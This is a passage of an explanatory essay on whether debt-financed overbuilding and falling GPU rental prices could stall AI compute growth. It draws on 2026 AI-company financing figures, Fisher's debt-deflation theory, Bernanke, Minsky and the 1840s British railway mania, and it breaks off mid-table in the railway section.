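# Could debt deflation and overbuilding stall the growth of AI computing?

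## How AI computing is built and paid for

Compute is the computing capacity that companies use to train, test and run AI models. Most of it comes from GPUs, chips that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Companies mount GPUs in servers, wire thousands of servers together and house them in data centers, which are buildings with heavy cooling equipment and large connections to the power grid. According to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which opened the research group Epoch AI's public database of such sites, the largest have the power capacity of a small country and cost tens of billions of dollars to build. When the database opened, 13 large American sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million "H100-equivalents" that chip makers had delivered worldwide, a measure based on Nvidia's widely used H100 GPU. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record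 for capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, more than tripling each year.

AI developers need compute both to make new models and to run existing ones for customers, and development can take the larger share. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed a prospectus in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reported that most of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. Anthropic told investors that its models depend on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute", as quoted in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

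Anthropic also has to arrange compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it, and it has underestimated its needs in the past, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Underestimating is expensive. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 the company bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which it said costs "significantly more" than compute under multi-year ones, and that it named this as a main reason for its $567 million operating loss. If the company buys too much, it also loses money, but it pays for the mistake years later. This difference in timing partly explains why developers sign such large contracts.

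### One dollar, from the user to the chip maker

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, spent about 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, based on the revenue of $16.956 billion and costs of $9.863 billion given in Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investor profile that draws on the amended prospectus. The figure was 48 cents a quarter earlier. For the whole of 2025 it was $1.60, more than customers paid. The gap between costs and revenue was even wider that year at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, relays press reports that OpenAI had costs of $34 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, and that close to half of those costs went to Microsoft. OpenAI therefore paid one supplier more than it received from all its customers. Much of the money moving down the supply chain still comes from investors.

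The 58 cents goes mainly to cloud companies, which own or lease the machines and rent them out. They use it to pay for electricity, staff, rent to building owners and interest to lenders. The lenders' share can be large. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs and has borrowed heavily to buy them, had revenue of $2.58 billion and net interest costs of $640 million in the second quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026), so interest took 25 cents of every dollar of revenue. If all of Anthropic's compute money went to a company with CoreWeave's debts, lenders would get about 14 cents of the user's original dollar. The true share is probably well below that, because Anthropic's main suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have much less debt relative to their revenue.

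The chip maker is usually paid first, even though it is furthest from the user. A cloud company buys the GPUs before any user has paid to use them, often with borrowed money. If users never pay, the chip maker has already made its sale, so the loss falls on the owner of the chips and then on the lender.

That is less true than it used to be, because chip makers have begun to finance their own customers. Nvidia agreed in September 2025 to a $6.3 billion deal to buy whatever data-center capacity CoreWeave cannot sell through early 2032, according to Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*. Broadcom, which makes chips that Anthropic uses, has arranged up to $42 billion of notes that cover Anthropic's chip rent. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the notes carry 9 percent interest. The interest compounds instead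 of falling due in cash, and at that rate a debt doubles in about eight years.

The loosest joint in the chain is the one nearest the user. Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, while Anthropic owes much of its compute bill however little its customers use, as Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out. By November 2026 Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion. Sacra's breakdown by date makes that number easier to judge:

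- About $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. Four quarters at the third-quarter level would bring in $67.8 billion, and the company also had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit. The coming year looks manageable.
- About $447.5 billion falls due before 2031, or some $105 billion a year on average. To hold compute at 58 cents on the dollar, Anthropic would need average revenue of around $180 billion a year. Sacra estimates that it was earning at a yearly rate of $80 billion at the end of October.

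Revenue has been growing fast enough to make the larger number conceivable. But the suppliers who build for Anthropic, and their lenders, are relying on growth that has not happened yet.

### The builders

Four kinds of company build or fill data centers. Hyperscalers are the very large cloud and internet companies: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Many analysts count Oracle as a fifth. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer companies that mainly rent out GPUs. Data-center landlords provide buildings with electricity and cooling, and tenants bring their own servers. AI developers, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, train the models and have mostly rented the computing power they need.

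Lenders are more willing to finance a data center leased to a hyperscaler than one leased to a neocloud, because a hyperscaler is more likely to pay, signs a longer lease and moves out less often, according to *Financing the Data Center Boom*, a guide by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb.

The categories also overlap. Anthropic has started to lease chips directly and place them in dedicated facilities that other companies run for it. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, Global Data Center Hub noted, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not started. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each supply Anthropic with compute, own part of it, compete with it and buy its models. When a supplier invests in its own customer, the supplier's money may pay for some of the customer's orders. The bond investor PIMCO warns that such demand can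 keep a boom going for a while but is not proof that end users will pay.

### The kinds of money

A builder's safest source of money is its own cash flow, since nobody can demand it back. The next safest is selling shares, as Anthropic did in May 2026 to raise $65 billion. Shareholders may lose everything, but the company doesn't have to repay them. Debt is riskier because a borrower that misses a payment can lose its assets or the whole company. Chicago Booth estimates the main kinds of AI debt as follows.

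| Kind of debt | Approximate amount | What the lender mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' corporate bonds | $520 billion | The income of the whole company |
| Project and data-center loans | $250 billion | Rent from the tenants of one facility |
| Private credit | $200 billion | Terms negotiated loan by loan |
| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | $60 billion | Income from particular assets |
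| Loans to specialist compute providers against GPUs and other assets | $35 billion | Rental income, then the sale of the assets |

Private credit is lending by investment funds that negotiate directly with the borrower and keep the loan until it ends. The $200 billion is a rough estimate, but *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) found a similar amount in loan records.

About half the total is ordinary hyperscaler bonds. A fall in the price of used GPUs would barely affect those, since the borrower repays them from advertising, shopping, software and its other businesses. It would affect chip-backed loans much more, because the GPUs are the collateral. The lender may seize and sell them if the borrower stops paying, and nobody yet knows how much a large batch of used GPUs would sell for. Many companies borrow both ways. CoreWeave's *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue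 Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand* lists a loan backed by computing equipment, a $1 billion investment from the trading firm Jane Street, and more than $10 billion of unsecured and convertible bonds, all in a single quarter.

The row for chip-backed loans looks small, but some special-purpose vehicles also have debt that depends on chips. These are separate companies that each own one project and carry its debt. Two recent ones have the same legal form but very different risks.

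Meta's financing vehicle, Beignet, funds a data center in Louisiana. It raised $27 billion in loans from private-credit funds and $3 billion in equity from the investment firm Blue Owl, according to World Finance's *Is computing power ABS on the horizon to fund AI?*. The debt stays off Meta's balance sheet, and Beignet repays it with income from a long lease to Meta (Carrier Management, 2026), so the lenders in effect hold Meta's promise to pay rent.

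The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up the other vehicle in June 2026. It borrowed $35 billion, as much as the whole bottom row of the table, bought chips and leased them to Anthropic. According to Chicago Booth, if Anthropic stops paying, the vehicle sells the chips, and Broadcom has guaranteed to make up the difference if they bring less than the outstanding debt. Holders of the senior notes, who have first claim, therefore rely on Broadcom, while holders of the junior notes rely on the resale price of the chips. But Anthropic would most likely default in a slump in demand for AI, which would also hurt Broadcom, as a seller of AI chips, just when it had to cover the shortfall.

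Much of this depends on leases. A landlord can borrow against the future rent from a signed lease, even though the lease is not a loan to the tenant. PIMCO puts the hyperscalers' future lease commitments not yet on their balance sheets at $822 billion, up from $675 billion at the end of February 2026.

### Chips last years, buildings last decades

Estimates of how a data center's cost is split depend on what is included. Aldasoro and colleagues use a rule of thumb that the building accounts for one quarter and the equipment inside for three quarters. Cleary Gottlieb puts the physical and electrical parts at 30 to 50 percent. By either estimate, at least half of the cost is for computing equipment, which ages fastest.

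Sources disagree on how quickly GPUs lose value. Chicago Booth says faster models displace them every two or three years, while A&O Shearman's *How data center financing rewrites the rulebook* gives the hardware a useful life of five years at most. Both can be right, because a displaced chip still works but rents for less. Economic life, the years in which an asset earns more than it costs to run, is the measure that matters for debt.

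Epoch AI has modeled the yearly cost of a typical data center with one gigawatt of computing equipment. It converts each purchase price into a yearly cost by multiplying it by a capital recovery factor, r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n), where r is the yearly cost of capital and n is the life in years. The shorter the life, the larger the factor. Epoch AI's factor is 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for buildings, so a dollar of servers costs nearly twice as much per year as a dollar of building. The whole site costs about $8.5 billion a year. That rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. A faster rival chip can shorten the equipment's useful life even if the equipment works as well as before.

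Electricity costs little compared with the hardware. Epoch AI's inputs for power use and price imply a bill of about $590 million a year, or about 7 percent of the total. Staff, maintenance and taxes add to running costs, but an owner who has already bought the chips can still gain by running them at prices far below full cost. Prices that low would make buying more chips unprofitable and could bankrupt the owner, even if all the existing GPUs kept running.

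Private-credit loans to AI-related companies run for 4.7 years on average, Aldasoro and colleagues found, which can be too long for chips and is too short for buildings. If a borrower repays a $100 million chip-backed loan in equal parts over five years, $60 million is still outstanding after two. If newer chips have cut the resale value of the old ones to $40 million by then, a lender who seizes them is $20 million short. A building's rent may repay its cost over decades, but the loan falls due long before that, so the owner has to refinance, repaying the old loan with a new one. If lenders are unwilling to lend that year, the owner can default even if the building is sound and has a good tenant.

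Power contracts add to the mismatch. Some of Anthropic's power and facility agreements run for 20 years, while its Broadcom chip leases run for five. A company that builds a gas plant for such a site needs the tenant to keep paying through four rounds of chips.

### Three links that can fail separately

Whether falling prices could stall AI depends on three claims, each of which could be true while the next is false:

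1. Prices of AI services or rented chips fall, and debts go bad.
2. Bad debts cut new building.
3. Less building slows the growth of AI capability.

Falling prices do not ruin borrowers if usage grows faster. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, yet its revenue rose by $5.4 billion. Long contracts also protect chip owners from falling market prices until the contracts expire or the customers default. Companies with large fixed payments are in danger if prices fall faster than usage grows and contracts no longer protect them. If they then sold their chips to raise cash, prices would fall further, a spiral that the economist Irving Fisher called debt deflation.

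Bad debts reduce building only if the next builder needs to borrow from the same lenders. If a neocloud goes bankrupt, a hyperscaler with cash can buy its data center and keep ordering equipment. It is now less certain how much cash hyperscalers will have to spare, because Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* found that their combined capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Lenders' losses on earlier data centers matter more as new ones depend more on borrowed money.

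If building halted, the existing stock of compute would keep running, and developers could move some of it from serving customers to research. They might even be able to rent more compute per dollar if distressed owners cut their prices. But total compute would stop growing, and developers would not get the ever-larger sites they now plan around. How much AI progress depends on that growth is a technical question that can't be answered from financial data.

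## Debt deflation in the United States, 1929–1933

Between 1929 and 1933, output in the United States fell by almost a third and consumer prices by almost a quarter, while unemployment rose from 3 to 25 percent, according to *The costs of deflations* (Borio, Erdem and colleagues, 2015). Irving Fisher, an economist at Yale, thought that debt was half of the cause of this collapse and falling prices were the other half. He laid out his argument in *The Debt-Deflation Theory of Great Depressions* (1933) as 49 numbered propositions, which he called his "creed" but also described as tentative.

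Fisher doubted that overproduction, overinvestment or overconfidence could explain a great depression on their own. He thought overinvestment did serious damage mainly when people invested borrowed money. He expected a milder slump from debt without falling prices, or from falling prices without much debt. The years before the Depression fit this view. Bernanke (1983) pointed out in *Non-Monetary Effects of the Financial Crisis* that prices had also dropped in 1921–22 without causing mass insolvency. Americans then borrowed heavily for the rest of the decade. Outstanding corporate bonds and notes grew from $26.1 billion in 1920 to $47.1 billion in 1928, and urban mortgages from $11 billion to $27 billion by 1929.

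Fisher thought people usually borrow this much because they see a real opportunity, such as a new invention, industry or market. An investor who expects to make 100 percent a year and can borrow at 6 percent will be tempted to borrow. People who hope only to resell at a profit join later, followed by reckless promoters and finally frauds. In Fisher's account, this can happen even if the invention does not disappoint.

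### Fisher's nine links

Fisher starts with a country that has too much debt and supposes that debtors or creditors take fright. He then derives nine consequences:

1. Debtors sell what they own in order to repay, at whatever price they can get.
2. As they pay off bank loans, bank deposits shrink. Deposits are most of the money people spend, so there is less money, and it also changes hands more slowly.
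3. The general price level falls. Each dollar buys more, and each dollar of debt is harder to earn.
4. The net worth of businesses falls faster than prices do. If a firm has assets of $100 and debts of $60, a fall of a quarter in the value of its assets cuts its net worth from $40 to $15. Some firms go bankrupt.
5. Profits fall in the same way.
6. Firms that are losing money cut output, trade and jobs.
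7. Losses, bankruptcies and unemployment make people pessimistic.
8. People hoard money, which slows its circulation further.
9. Interest rates fall in dollars but rise in real terms. A borrower who pays 3 percent while prices fall by 10 percent a year is really paying about 14 percent.

This is a logical order, but Fisher also gave a rough timetable of an actual depression. In it, pessimism comes first and returns at nearly every stage, and construction falls only after bankruptcies have risen and profits have dropped. Fisher also noted that everything on the list except the debt and the interest on it comes about through falling prices. Most of these events would therefore not happen if the general price level held steady.

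Fisher's chain accounts better for the deepening of the Depression than for its start. Bernanke found that industrial production had already fallen by 25 percent by October 1930, while outstanding bank credit had hardly declined. Credit began its long contraction only with the first banking crisis, that November. Bernanke (1994), in *The Macroeconomics of the Great Depression*, attributes the scarcity of money mainly to central banks and the gold standard, under which countries tied their currencies to gold. The Federal Reserve tightened its policy in 1928 to curb stock speculation. Over the next two years the monetary base (cash plus bank reserves) shrank by about 6 percent, even though American gold reserves grew by more than 10 percent.

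### The arithmetic of a heavier debt

Fisher estimated that by March 1933 liquidation had cut debts by about 20 percent, while the buying power of a dollar had risen by about 75 percent. Measured in goods, the remaining debt was therefore larger than the original one:

0.80 × 1.75 = 1.40

Fisher described a paradox in which "the more the debtors pay, the more they owe." Debtors had reduced their dollar debts by a fifth, but because prices had fallen, the remaining debt was 40 percent larger in real terms than the total had been in 1929.

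If debts shrink by a fraction d and prices fall by a fraction p, the real burden changes by a factor of (1 − d) / (1 − p), so it grows whenever p is larger than d. The result depends heavily on which prices one uses. Fisher used wholesale commodity prices, and a 75 percent rise in the dollar's buying power means that these had fallen by 43 percent. Consumer prices fell by only about a quarter, which raises the dollar's buying power by about a third and the real burden by about 7 percent (0.80 × 1.33 = 1.07). Hourly wages in manufacturing fell by about a fifth, according to Borio and colleagues, so the burden measured in hours of factory work did not change (0.80 × 1.25 = 1.00).

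The paradox was thus severe for farmers, who sold at wholesale prices, and slight for factory workers who kept a full week's work, though many lost hours or jobs. People pay their debts from income, which depends on how much they sell as well as the price. Bernanke cites an estimate that debt service rose from 9 percent of national income in 1929 to 19.8 percent in 1932–33. At the start of 1933, the owners of 45 percent of American farms were behind on their payments. A year later, 62 percent of mortgaged owner-occupied homes in Cleveland were in default. These figures are better evidence of distress than the 1.40 figure, though they partly reflect the fall in output that Fisher was trying to explain.

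Fisher thought that if debts are small enough, debtors can pay them down faster than prices fall, and the economy recovers. Debts due immediately are more dangerous than debts due in ten years, and loans that the creditor can call in at any time are the most dangerous.

Fisher's cure was to raise prices back to the level at which people had borrowed. He also proposed a test: a depression should not spread easily to a country whose price level is stable or rising. Bernanke later made a similar comparison across up to 26 countries. Those that left the gold standard were free to expand their money supply, and over 1932–35 their manufacturing output rose by about 36 percent relative to that of the countries that stayed. This strongly supports Fisher's view that deflation does harm. It is weaker evidence about the role of debt, because deflation can also cause unemployment by making labor too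 expensive when wages fall more slowly than prices. Bernanke found support for both the debt and wage mechanisms.

### Why a creditor's gain does not cancel a debtor's loss

President Roosevelt eventually took Fisher's advice to raise prices, but academic economists objected to Fisher's theory. They argued that when falling prices raise the real value of a debt, the creditor gains exactly what the debtor loses, so the country as a whole is no poorer. Total spending should fall only if debtors spend more of each extra dollar than creditors do, and that difference would have to be implausibly large to produce a depression.

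Bernanke replied in 1983 that debt deflation does damage by disrupting lending. He defined the "cost of credit intermediation" as the cost of getting savings into the hands of good borrowers, including screening, monitoring and losses on bad borrowers. Collateral keeps this cost low because it limits the bank's loss and gives the borrower a reason to be careful. But falling prices shrink collateral relative to debt. A borrower with a sound project but nothing left to pledge becomes a poor risk, and banks usually refuse such borrowers instead of charging them more. Even a creditor made richer by deflation has no safe way to lend to that borrower.

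Bank failures made matters worse by reducing lending. About 5.6 percent of American banks failed in 1930, 10.5 percent in 1931, 7.8 percent in 1932 and 12.9 percent in 1933. The survivors feared runs, so they moved money out of loans and into assets they could sell quickly. In October 1931 alone, bank loans shrank by an amount equal to 31 percent of that month's personal income. A few very safe borrowers could borrow cheaply, but credit was hard to get for everyone else. The gap between yields on medium-grade corporate bonds and government bonds widened from 2.5 percentage points in 1929–30 to nearly 8 points by mid-1932.

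Small companies fared much worse than large ones. Corporations with more than $50 million of assets stayed profitable as a group throughout the period, while those with $50,000 or less lost a third of their capital in 1932. Most of the larger corporations had enough cash to pay for any expansion they wanted, but they were reluctant to expand. This led Bernanke to think that the credit squeeze did harm mainly by reducing what households and small firms could buy.

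Bernanke estimated that unexpected changes in money or prices account for no more than half of the fall in output between mid-1930 and March 1933, and that adding the failures of banks and businesses improves the fit. He conceded in the 1994 lecture that this was not conclusive. Failures jumped in 1931 and 1932, so any other cause of the second plunge in output would look the same in the data. Comparisons between countries are more convincing. After allowing for gold-standard membership, a year of banking panic was associated with growth in manufacturing output about 9 percentage points lower, but with no effect on wholesale prices. This suggests that the loss of lending mattered apart from the loss of money.

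But this evidence is about banks, and there was too little data on debts to test the borrowers' side in the same way. The best hint about borrowers comes from Canada, where many debtors defaulted even though the banks were in no serious danger of runs. Canadian banks still shifted from loans to safer assets.

### Collateral that loses value as its owners sell it

Bernanke takes the fall in collateral values as given, but forced selling can also cause it. Suppose a company owns $100 million of machines and owes $80 million, and its loan requires the debt to stay at or below 80 percent of the machines' value. If the price of such machines drops by 5 percent, they are worth $95 million, and the company's own stake shrinks from $20 million to $15 million. To get back to 80 percent, it has to sell $20 million of machines, about a fifth of what it owns, and use the money to repay debt. If several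 companies do this at once, the price drops again and they all have to sell more. A company whose loan has no such requirement can wait, as long as it keeps up its payments.

Kiyotaki and Moore (1997), in *Credit Cycles*, built a model of this loop. It has two groups of landowners. "Farmers" use land more productively, but nobody can force them to work, so lenders lend only against the land itself. "Gatherers" are less productive and have no trouble borrowing. A farmer with k units of land can borrow an amount b only if

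R × b ≤ q′ × k

where R is one plus the interest rate and q′ is next period's price of land. The down payment on a unit of land is the part of today's price q that the farmer cannot borrow, q − q′/R. If land costs $100, its price is steady and interest is 1 percent a quarter, the down payment is about $1. A farmer with debts like that loses everything if the price falls by 1 percent.

A bad harvest reduces the farmers' wealth. They can afford less land, so they earn less the next year and can then afford even less. The gatherers have to take up the land the farmers give up, and they will do so only at a lower price. Buyers foresee this, so today's price falls at once to reflect many years of weak demand, which reduces the farmers' wealth again. Most of the damage comes from these expectations. In the basic model, they move the price of land 1/(R − 1) times as much as the immediate fall in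 demand does, or 100 times as much at an interest rate of 1 percent a quarter.

That number should be treated with caution, because Kiyotaki and Moore themselves call the basic model's leverage unreasonably high. In a more realistic version, where farmers' debts are 63 percent of their assets, a one-time change of 1 percent in output moves the price of land by 0.37 percent. This effect is small, but without limits on credit the price would not move at all. The farmers' landholdings also keep changing for more than a year after the change in output.

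The objection about creditors' gains does not hold in this model, because output falls when land passes from farmers to people who use it less productively. The model also contains no money, so the loop does not require a general deflation. The loop can also spread, because a shock to one industry hurts another almost as much when both borrow against the same kind of land.

Land is an odd stand-in for a GPU, though, because its supply is fixed and it never wears out. Manufacturers make faster GPUs every year, and the old ones lose value even if nobody is forced to sell. New supply should deepen the fall in price. But a chip with three good years left is worth only three years of rent, so pessimism about the distant future can't lower its price much. The model does not show which effect is larger, because its only asset that wears out has no resale value and cannot serve as collateral.

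Historical data support the idea that collateral prices matter most. Borio and colleagues examined up to 38 economies between 1870 and 2013 and found only a weak link between falling consumer prices and slow growth, apart from the years around the Depression. Under the classical gold standard, before 1914, output per person grew by 1.5 percent in years of deflation and 1.6 percent in years of inflation. They found no sign that high debt had made falling consumer prices more harmful, though high private debt did seem to make falling property prices more harmful. These findings are a serious problem for Fisher's theory as a general law about deflation, but less so for his account of the early 1930s, when prices and output clearly fell together.

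### One borrower in three classes

Fisher said little about how to tell which debts are dangerous before prices start to fall. In *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (1992), Hyman Minsky, an economist who drew on both Fisher and John Maynard Keynes, sorted borrowers into three classes by how much of their debt payments their income covers. A hedge borrower can pay both interest and principal from income. A speculative borrower can pay the interest but has to refinance the principal. A Ponzi borrower cannot pay even the interest, and has to borrow more or sell assets. The term "Ponzi" here does not imply fraud.

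A company can go through all three without borrowing another dollar. For example, a company might owe $100 million at 8 percent interest and have to repay $20 million of principal a year, so $28 million is due in the first year. It rents out machines that cost $10 million a year to run, whatever the rental price.

| Rental price | Revenue | Cash after running costs | Class | What happens to the $28 million due |
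|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the original level | $50 million | $40 million | Hedge | The company pays all of it |
| Down by half | $25 million | $15 million | Speculative | It pays the interest and $7 million of principal, and has to refinance $13 million |
| Down by 70 percent | $15 million | $5 million | Ponzi | It is $3 million short on the interest alone |

Halving the price cuts the company's cash by more than 60 percent because its running costs stay the same. In the last row, a lender who refinances everything and lends the missing $3 million is owed $103 million at the end of the year. The notes that cover Anthropic's chip rent also grow this way, but by agreement.

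Higher interest rates can do the same damage as lower prices. If the company in the middle row has a floating-rate loan and the rate rises from 8 to 16 percent, it owes $16 million in interest but has only $15 million of cash. It has gone from a speculative borrower to a Ponzi one, even though it has lost no customers. Minsky expected this to happen when a central bank fights inflation in an economy full of speculative borrowers. These borrowers then try to sell assets to raise cash, and asset prices may collapse.

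Minsky's best-known claim is that long periods of prosperity move an economy from hedge finance toward the other two classes. He described bankers as "merchants of debt" who profit by inventing new kinds of loan. Interest-only loans are tempting because they would let the company above borrow much more. In a good year, its $40 million of cash covers interest and principal payments on about $143 million of debt, but it would cover the interest alone on $500 million. After several years of every borrower paying on time, a lender who still insists on yearly repayments of principal will lose business to one who does not.

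Bernanke objected in the 1983 paper that Minsky had to abandon the assumption of rational behavior to get this result. The objection to the theory is fair, although a lender who is paid for making loans rather than holding them may rationally behave this way. A bigger limitation is that Minsky's claim can help identify fragile borrowers but not predict when they will fail. Minsky also thought a repeat of 1929–33 had become much less likely because modern governments support profits when investment falls.

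In his account, profits need that support because they depend on investment. In the simplest version of the model, total profits equal total investment, since one company's spending on equipment is another company's income. Borrowers can therefore get into trouble when other companies stop building, even if final customers are still paying.

### When only one industry's price falls

A fall in the price of GPU time is a sector price fall, not a deflation in Fisher's sense, because one industry's product gets cheaper while the general price level holds steady. The industry's debts are still fixed in dollars, so Fisher's arithmetic still works if debt is measured in the industry's own product. If a company that rents out GPUs repays 20 percent of its debt while the rental price falls by 43 percent, its remaining debt is worth 1.40 times as many GPU-hours as the original debt was at the old price.

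In one respect this company is worse off than a debtor in 1933. Wages fell along with prices then, but when prices fall in only one sector, the company pays as much as before for staff and electricity. If its chips are already rented around the clock, it also can't make up the lost revenue by selling more. When lower prices attract more use, the extra revenue goes to owners of spare or newly bought chips. An AI developer is in a better position because it can sell more of its service by renting more machines at the lower price.

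People outside the industry mostly gain. A farmer with a mortgage owes no more than before, and customers pay less for the product. If the price fell because new chips do more work per dollar, total output rises. Cheap AI therefore doesn't necessarily make debts unpayable. The economist Wray argues in *Minsky's Vision and the Coming AI-Induced Crash* that if AI produces "infinite abundance", prices will fall toward zero and leave no revenue to service debt. But revenue can rise while prices fall, as Anthropic's did in the third quarter of 2026. Some lenders may still lose everything, because the new revenue may not go to the companies that owe them money.

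The largest difference is that repayment in Fisher's account shrinks the money supply, which lowers the prices debtors receive. A few GPU companies paying off their loans don't lower GPU rental prices in this way, so repaying does reduce a company's real debt. Selling chips also affects rents less than one might expect, because a sale only changes who owns a chip. Unless the chip had been idle, the number of GPU-hours for rent stays the same.

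Forced selling can push down the price of used chips, and so the value of the collateral. Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity*, explained why the fall in price could be severe. The natural buyers of specialized equipment are other companies in the same industry, and they are likely to be in trouble at the same time. The equipment then sells for less than it is worth in its best use. *Does industry-wide distress affect defaulted firms?* tested this on American companies that defaulted between 1982 and 1999. Creditors recovered significantly less when the whole industry was in distress. The effect was particularly strong when the surviving companies were short of cash and the assets were of little use to other industries. GPUs are specialized, which is bad for lenders who hold them as collateral, but some of the natural buyers are hyperscalers with far more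 cash than any neocloud.

Fisher's links fare as follows when only the price of GPU time falls:

| Fisher's link | In a sector price fall |
|---|---|
| Forced selling | Survives, if loans fall due or lenders can demand early repayment |
| Less money in circulation | Does not survive, unless the losses cripple banks |
| A falling general price level | Does not survive |
| Falling net worth and bankruptcies | Survives for indebted owners of chips, and spreads to their lenders |
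| Falling profits | Survives for companies that rent out chips, while their customers save money |
| Less output and employment | Survives for construction and chip orders, but existing chips keep running if rents cover running costs |
| Pessimism | Survives among investors in the industry |
| Hoarding | Survives in a narrower form, as lenders avoid the industry and lend elsewhere |
| Higher real interest rates | Survives for borrowers in the industry, but not for others |

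Companies with plenty of cash can ignore most of this table, but not the rental price of chips. Rents below the full cost of a new chip can stop new building even if nobody goes bankrupt and lenders stay calm. Building becomes worthwhile again when demand catches up with the existing stock of chips, or when new chips become cheap enough to make money at the lower rent.

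## The British railway mania of the 1840s

Between 1843 and 1850, private companies more than tripled the length of railway open in the United Kingdom, from 2,044 to 6,621 miles, and many of the shareholders who paid for it lost heavily. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko 2010) puts spending on railway construction in the peak year, 1847, at £43.9 million, or 7.3 percent of GDP. *Bubbles and Leverage* (Campbell 2010) cites an older estimate of 6.7 percent. Almost all the money came from individuals. Odlyzko notes elsewhere that railway builders in 1847 employed about twice as many laborers as the British Army had soldiers.

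### A first boom that paid off

The Liverpool and Manchester, the first modern passenger railway, opened in 1830. From 1835 it paid its shareholders 9 to 10 percent a year, when government bonds paid about 3. A rush of new companies followed in 1836 and 1837 and ended in a financial panic. Construction went far over budget, and many shareholders struggled to find the money they had promised. The companies still finished about 2,000 of the 2,200 miles that Parliament had authorized, and most of the lines became profitable. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, calls this boom "wildly speculative" and successful. In his sketch of a typical railway, a £20 share fell to £10 and then climbed to £40 by 1845. Investors learned from the boom to hold on through a crash, which proved to be a mistake ten years later.

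The next boom also began with good business. Harvests were plentiful, credit was cheap and the railways cut their fares. Between 1843 and 1846, the ten largest lines' revenue rose 41 percent from passengers and 42 percent from goods, while their track grew only 25 percent (Campbell 2012, *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*). Dividends on established lines rose from 4.4 percent of paid-in capital at the start of 1843 to 7.3 percent in July 1847.

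Promoters rushed to copy them. Each new line needed an act of Parliament, because only Parliament could force landowners to sell. Parliament authorized 91 miles in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. The mileage authorized in 1846 alone was more than twice the length of the whole network in 1843.

### Shares with a debt attached

Few investors could have paid for all this at once, and the companies let them spread the payments. A buyer typically paid about a tenth of a share's face value up front and promised the rest in instalments, known as calls, which the company demanded as construction went on. At the end of 1845, 186 new railways had shares on the London market with a total face value of £158.0 million. Investors had paid in £15.6 million, enough to build at most 18 of them. They still owed £142 million, more than a quarter of that year's GDP.

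Although the shares were equity, the calls worked like debt, because a shareholder owed a fixed number of pounds whatever had happened to the share price. Under an act of 1845, if a shareholder was two months late, the company could sue for the money with interest, or start proceedings to take back the shares and sell them.

Partly paid shares also magnified gains and losses, as borrowing does. Suppose an investor has paid £2 on a £20 share and owes £18. If a fully paid share in the same line falls 15 percent, from £20 to £17, the partly paid share is worth £17 − £18, or minus £1. The investor has lost the £2 deposit and another £1. Investors who bought new railway shares from the promoters in 1845 and sold on the first day of trading made 107 percent on average, but Campbell calculates that they would have made about 7 percent if they had had to pay in full.

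When railway companies called for further payments on their shares, shareholders sold those shares or others to raise the money. Campbell studied 971 calls between 1843 and 1850 and found that a share did 9.7 percent worse than the railway index in the week of a call. Over five weeks the gap was 4.7 percent, so about half of the underperformance was temporary. Fisher's account of debt deflation begins with this kind of forced selling.

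But here the shareholders owed money to the railway. A neocloud that depends on new loans may have to stop building when lenders lose confidence, whereas a railway whose share price had halved could still collect the money its shareholders had promised. Some shareholders did default. Campbell found that they did so significantly more often when the share was worth less than the call, and one railway of the 1830s had lost almost a quarter of its shares this way. Railways also had some ordinary debt. In Odlyzko's typical case, the company could borrow up to a third of its share capital.

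### Share prices fell first

Railway shares peaked on August 8, 1845. The index in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) had fallen 18 percent by the end of November and 66 percent by its low in April 1850. A different index, used by Odlyzko, fell 64 percent between July 1845 and October 1849. The first drop came as potato blight and a bad harvest hit the economy and the Bank of England raised interest rates. Investors were also finding out how many rivals their railways would have, because promoters were rushing to meet Parliament's November 30 deadline for new plans.

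After that, share prices stayed roughly level for a year while construction spending more than doubled. In 1847 many banks and merchants failed, and a parliamentary committee listed railway spending among the causes. The government ended the panic by telling the Bank of England to supply money to the market, even though this broke the law. Railway spending fell by a quarter in 1848 but was still higher than in 1846. In October 1848 several leading companies announced that they would drop much of their planned construction. In 1849 they cut dividends sharply, and investigators found that George Hudson, the most powerful man in the industry, had falsified accounts and stolen from shareholders.

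The table sets Campbell's index of established railways, which gives a few dated values, beside Odlyzko's yearly figures for spending and track.

| Year | Share prices (January 1843 = 1,000) | Railway spending as a share of GDP | Miles open | Miles added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 1,000 in January | 1.0% | 2,044 | 105 |
| 1844 | Rising | 1.0% | 2,148 | 104 |
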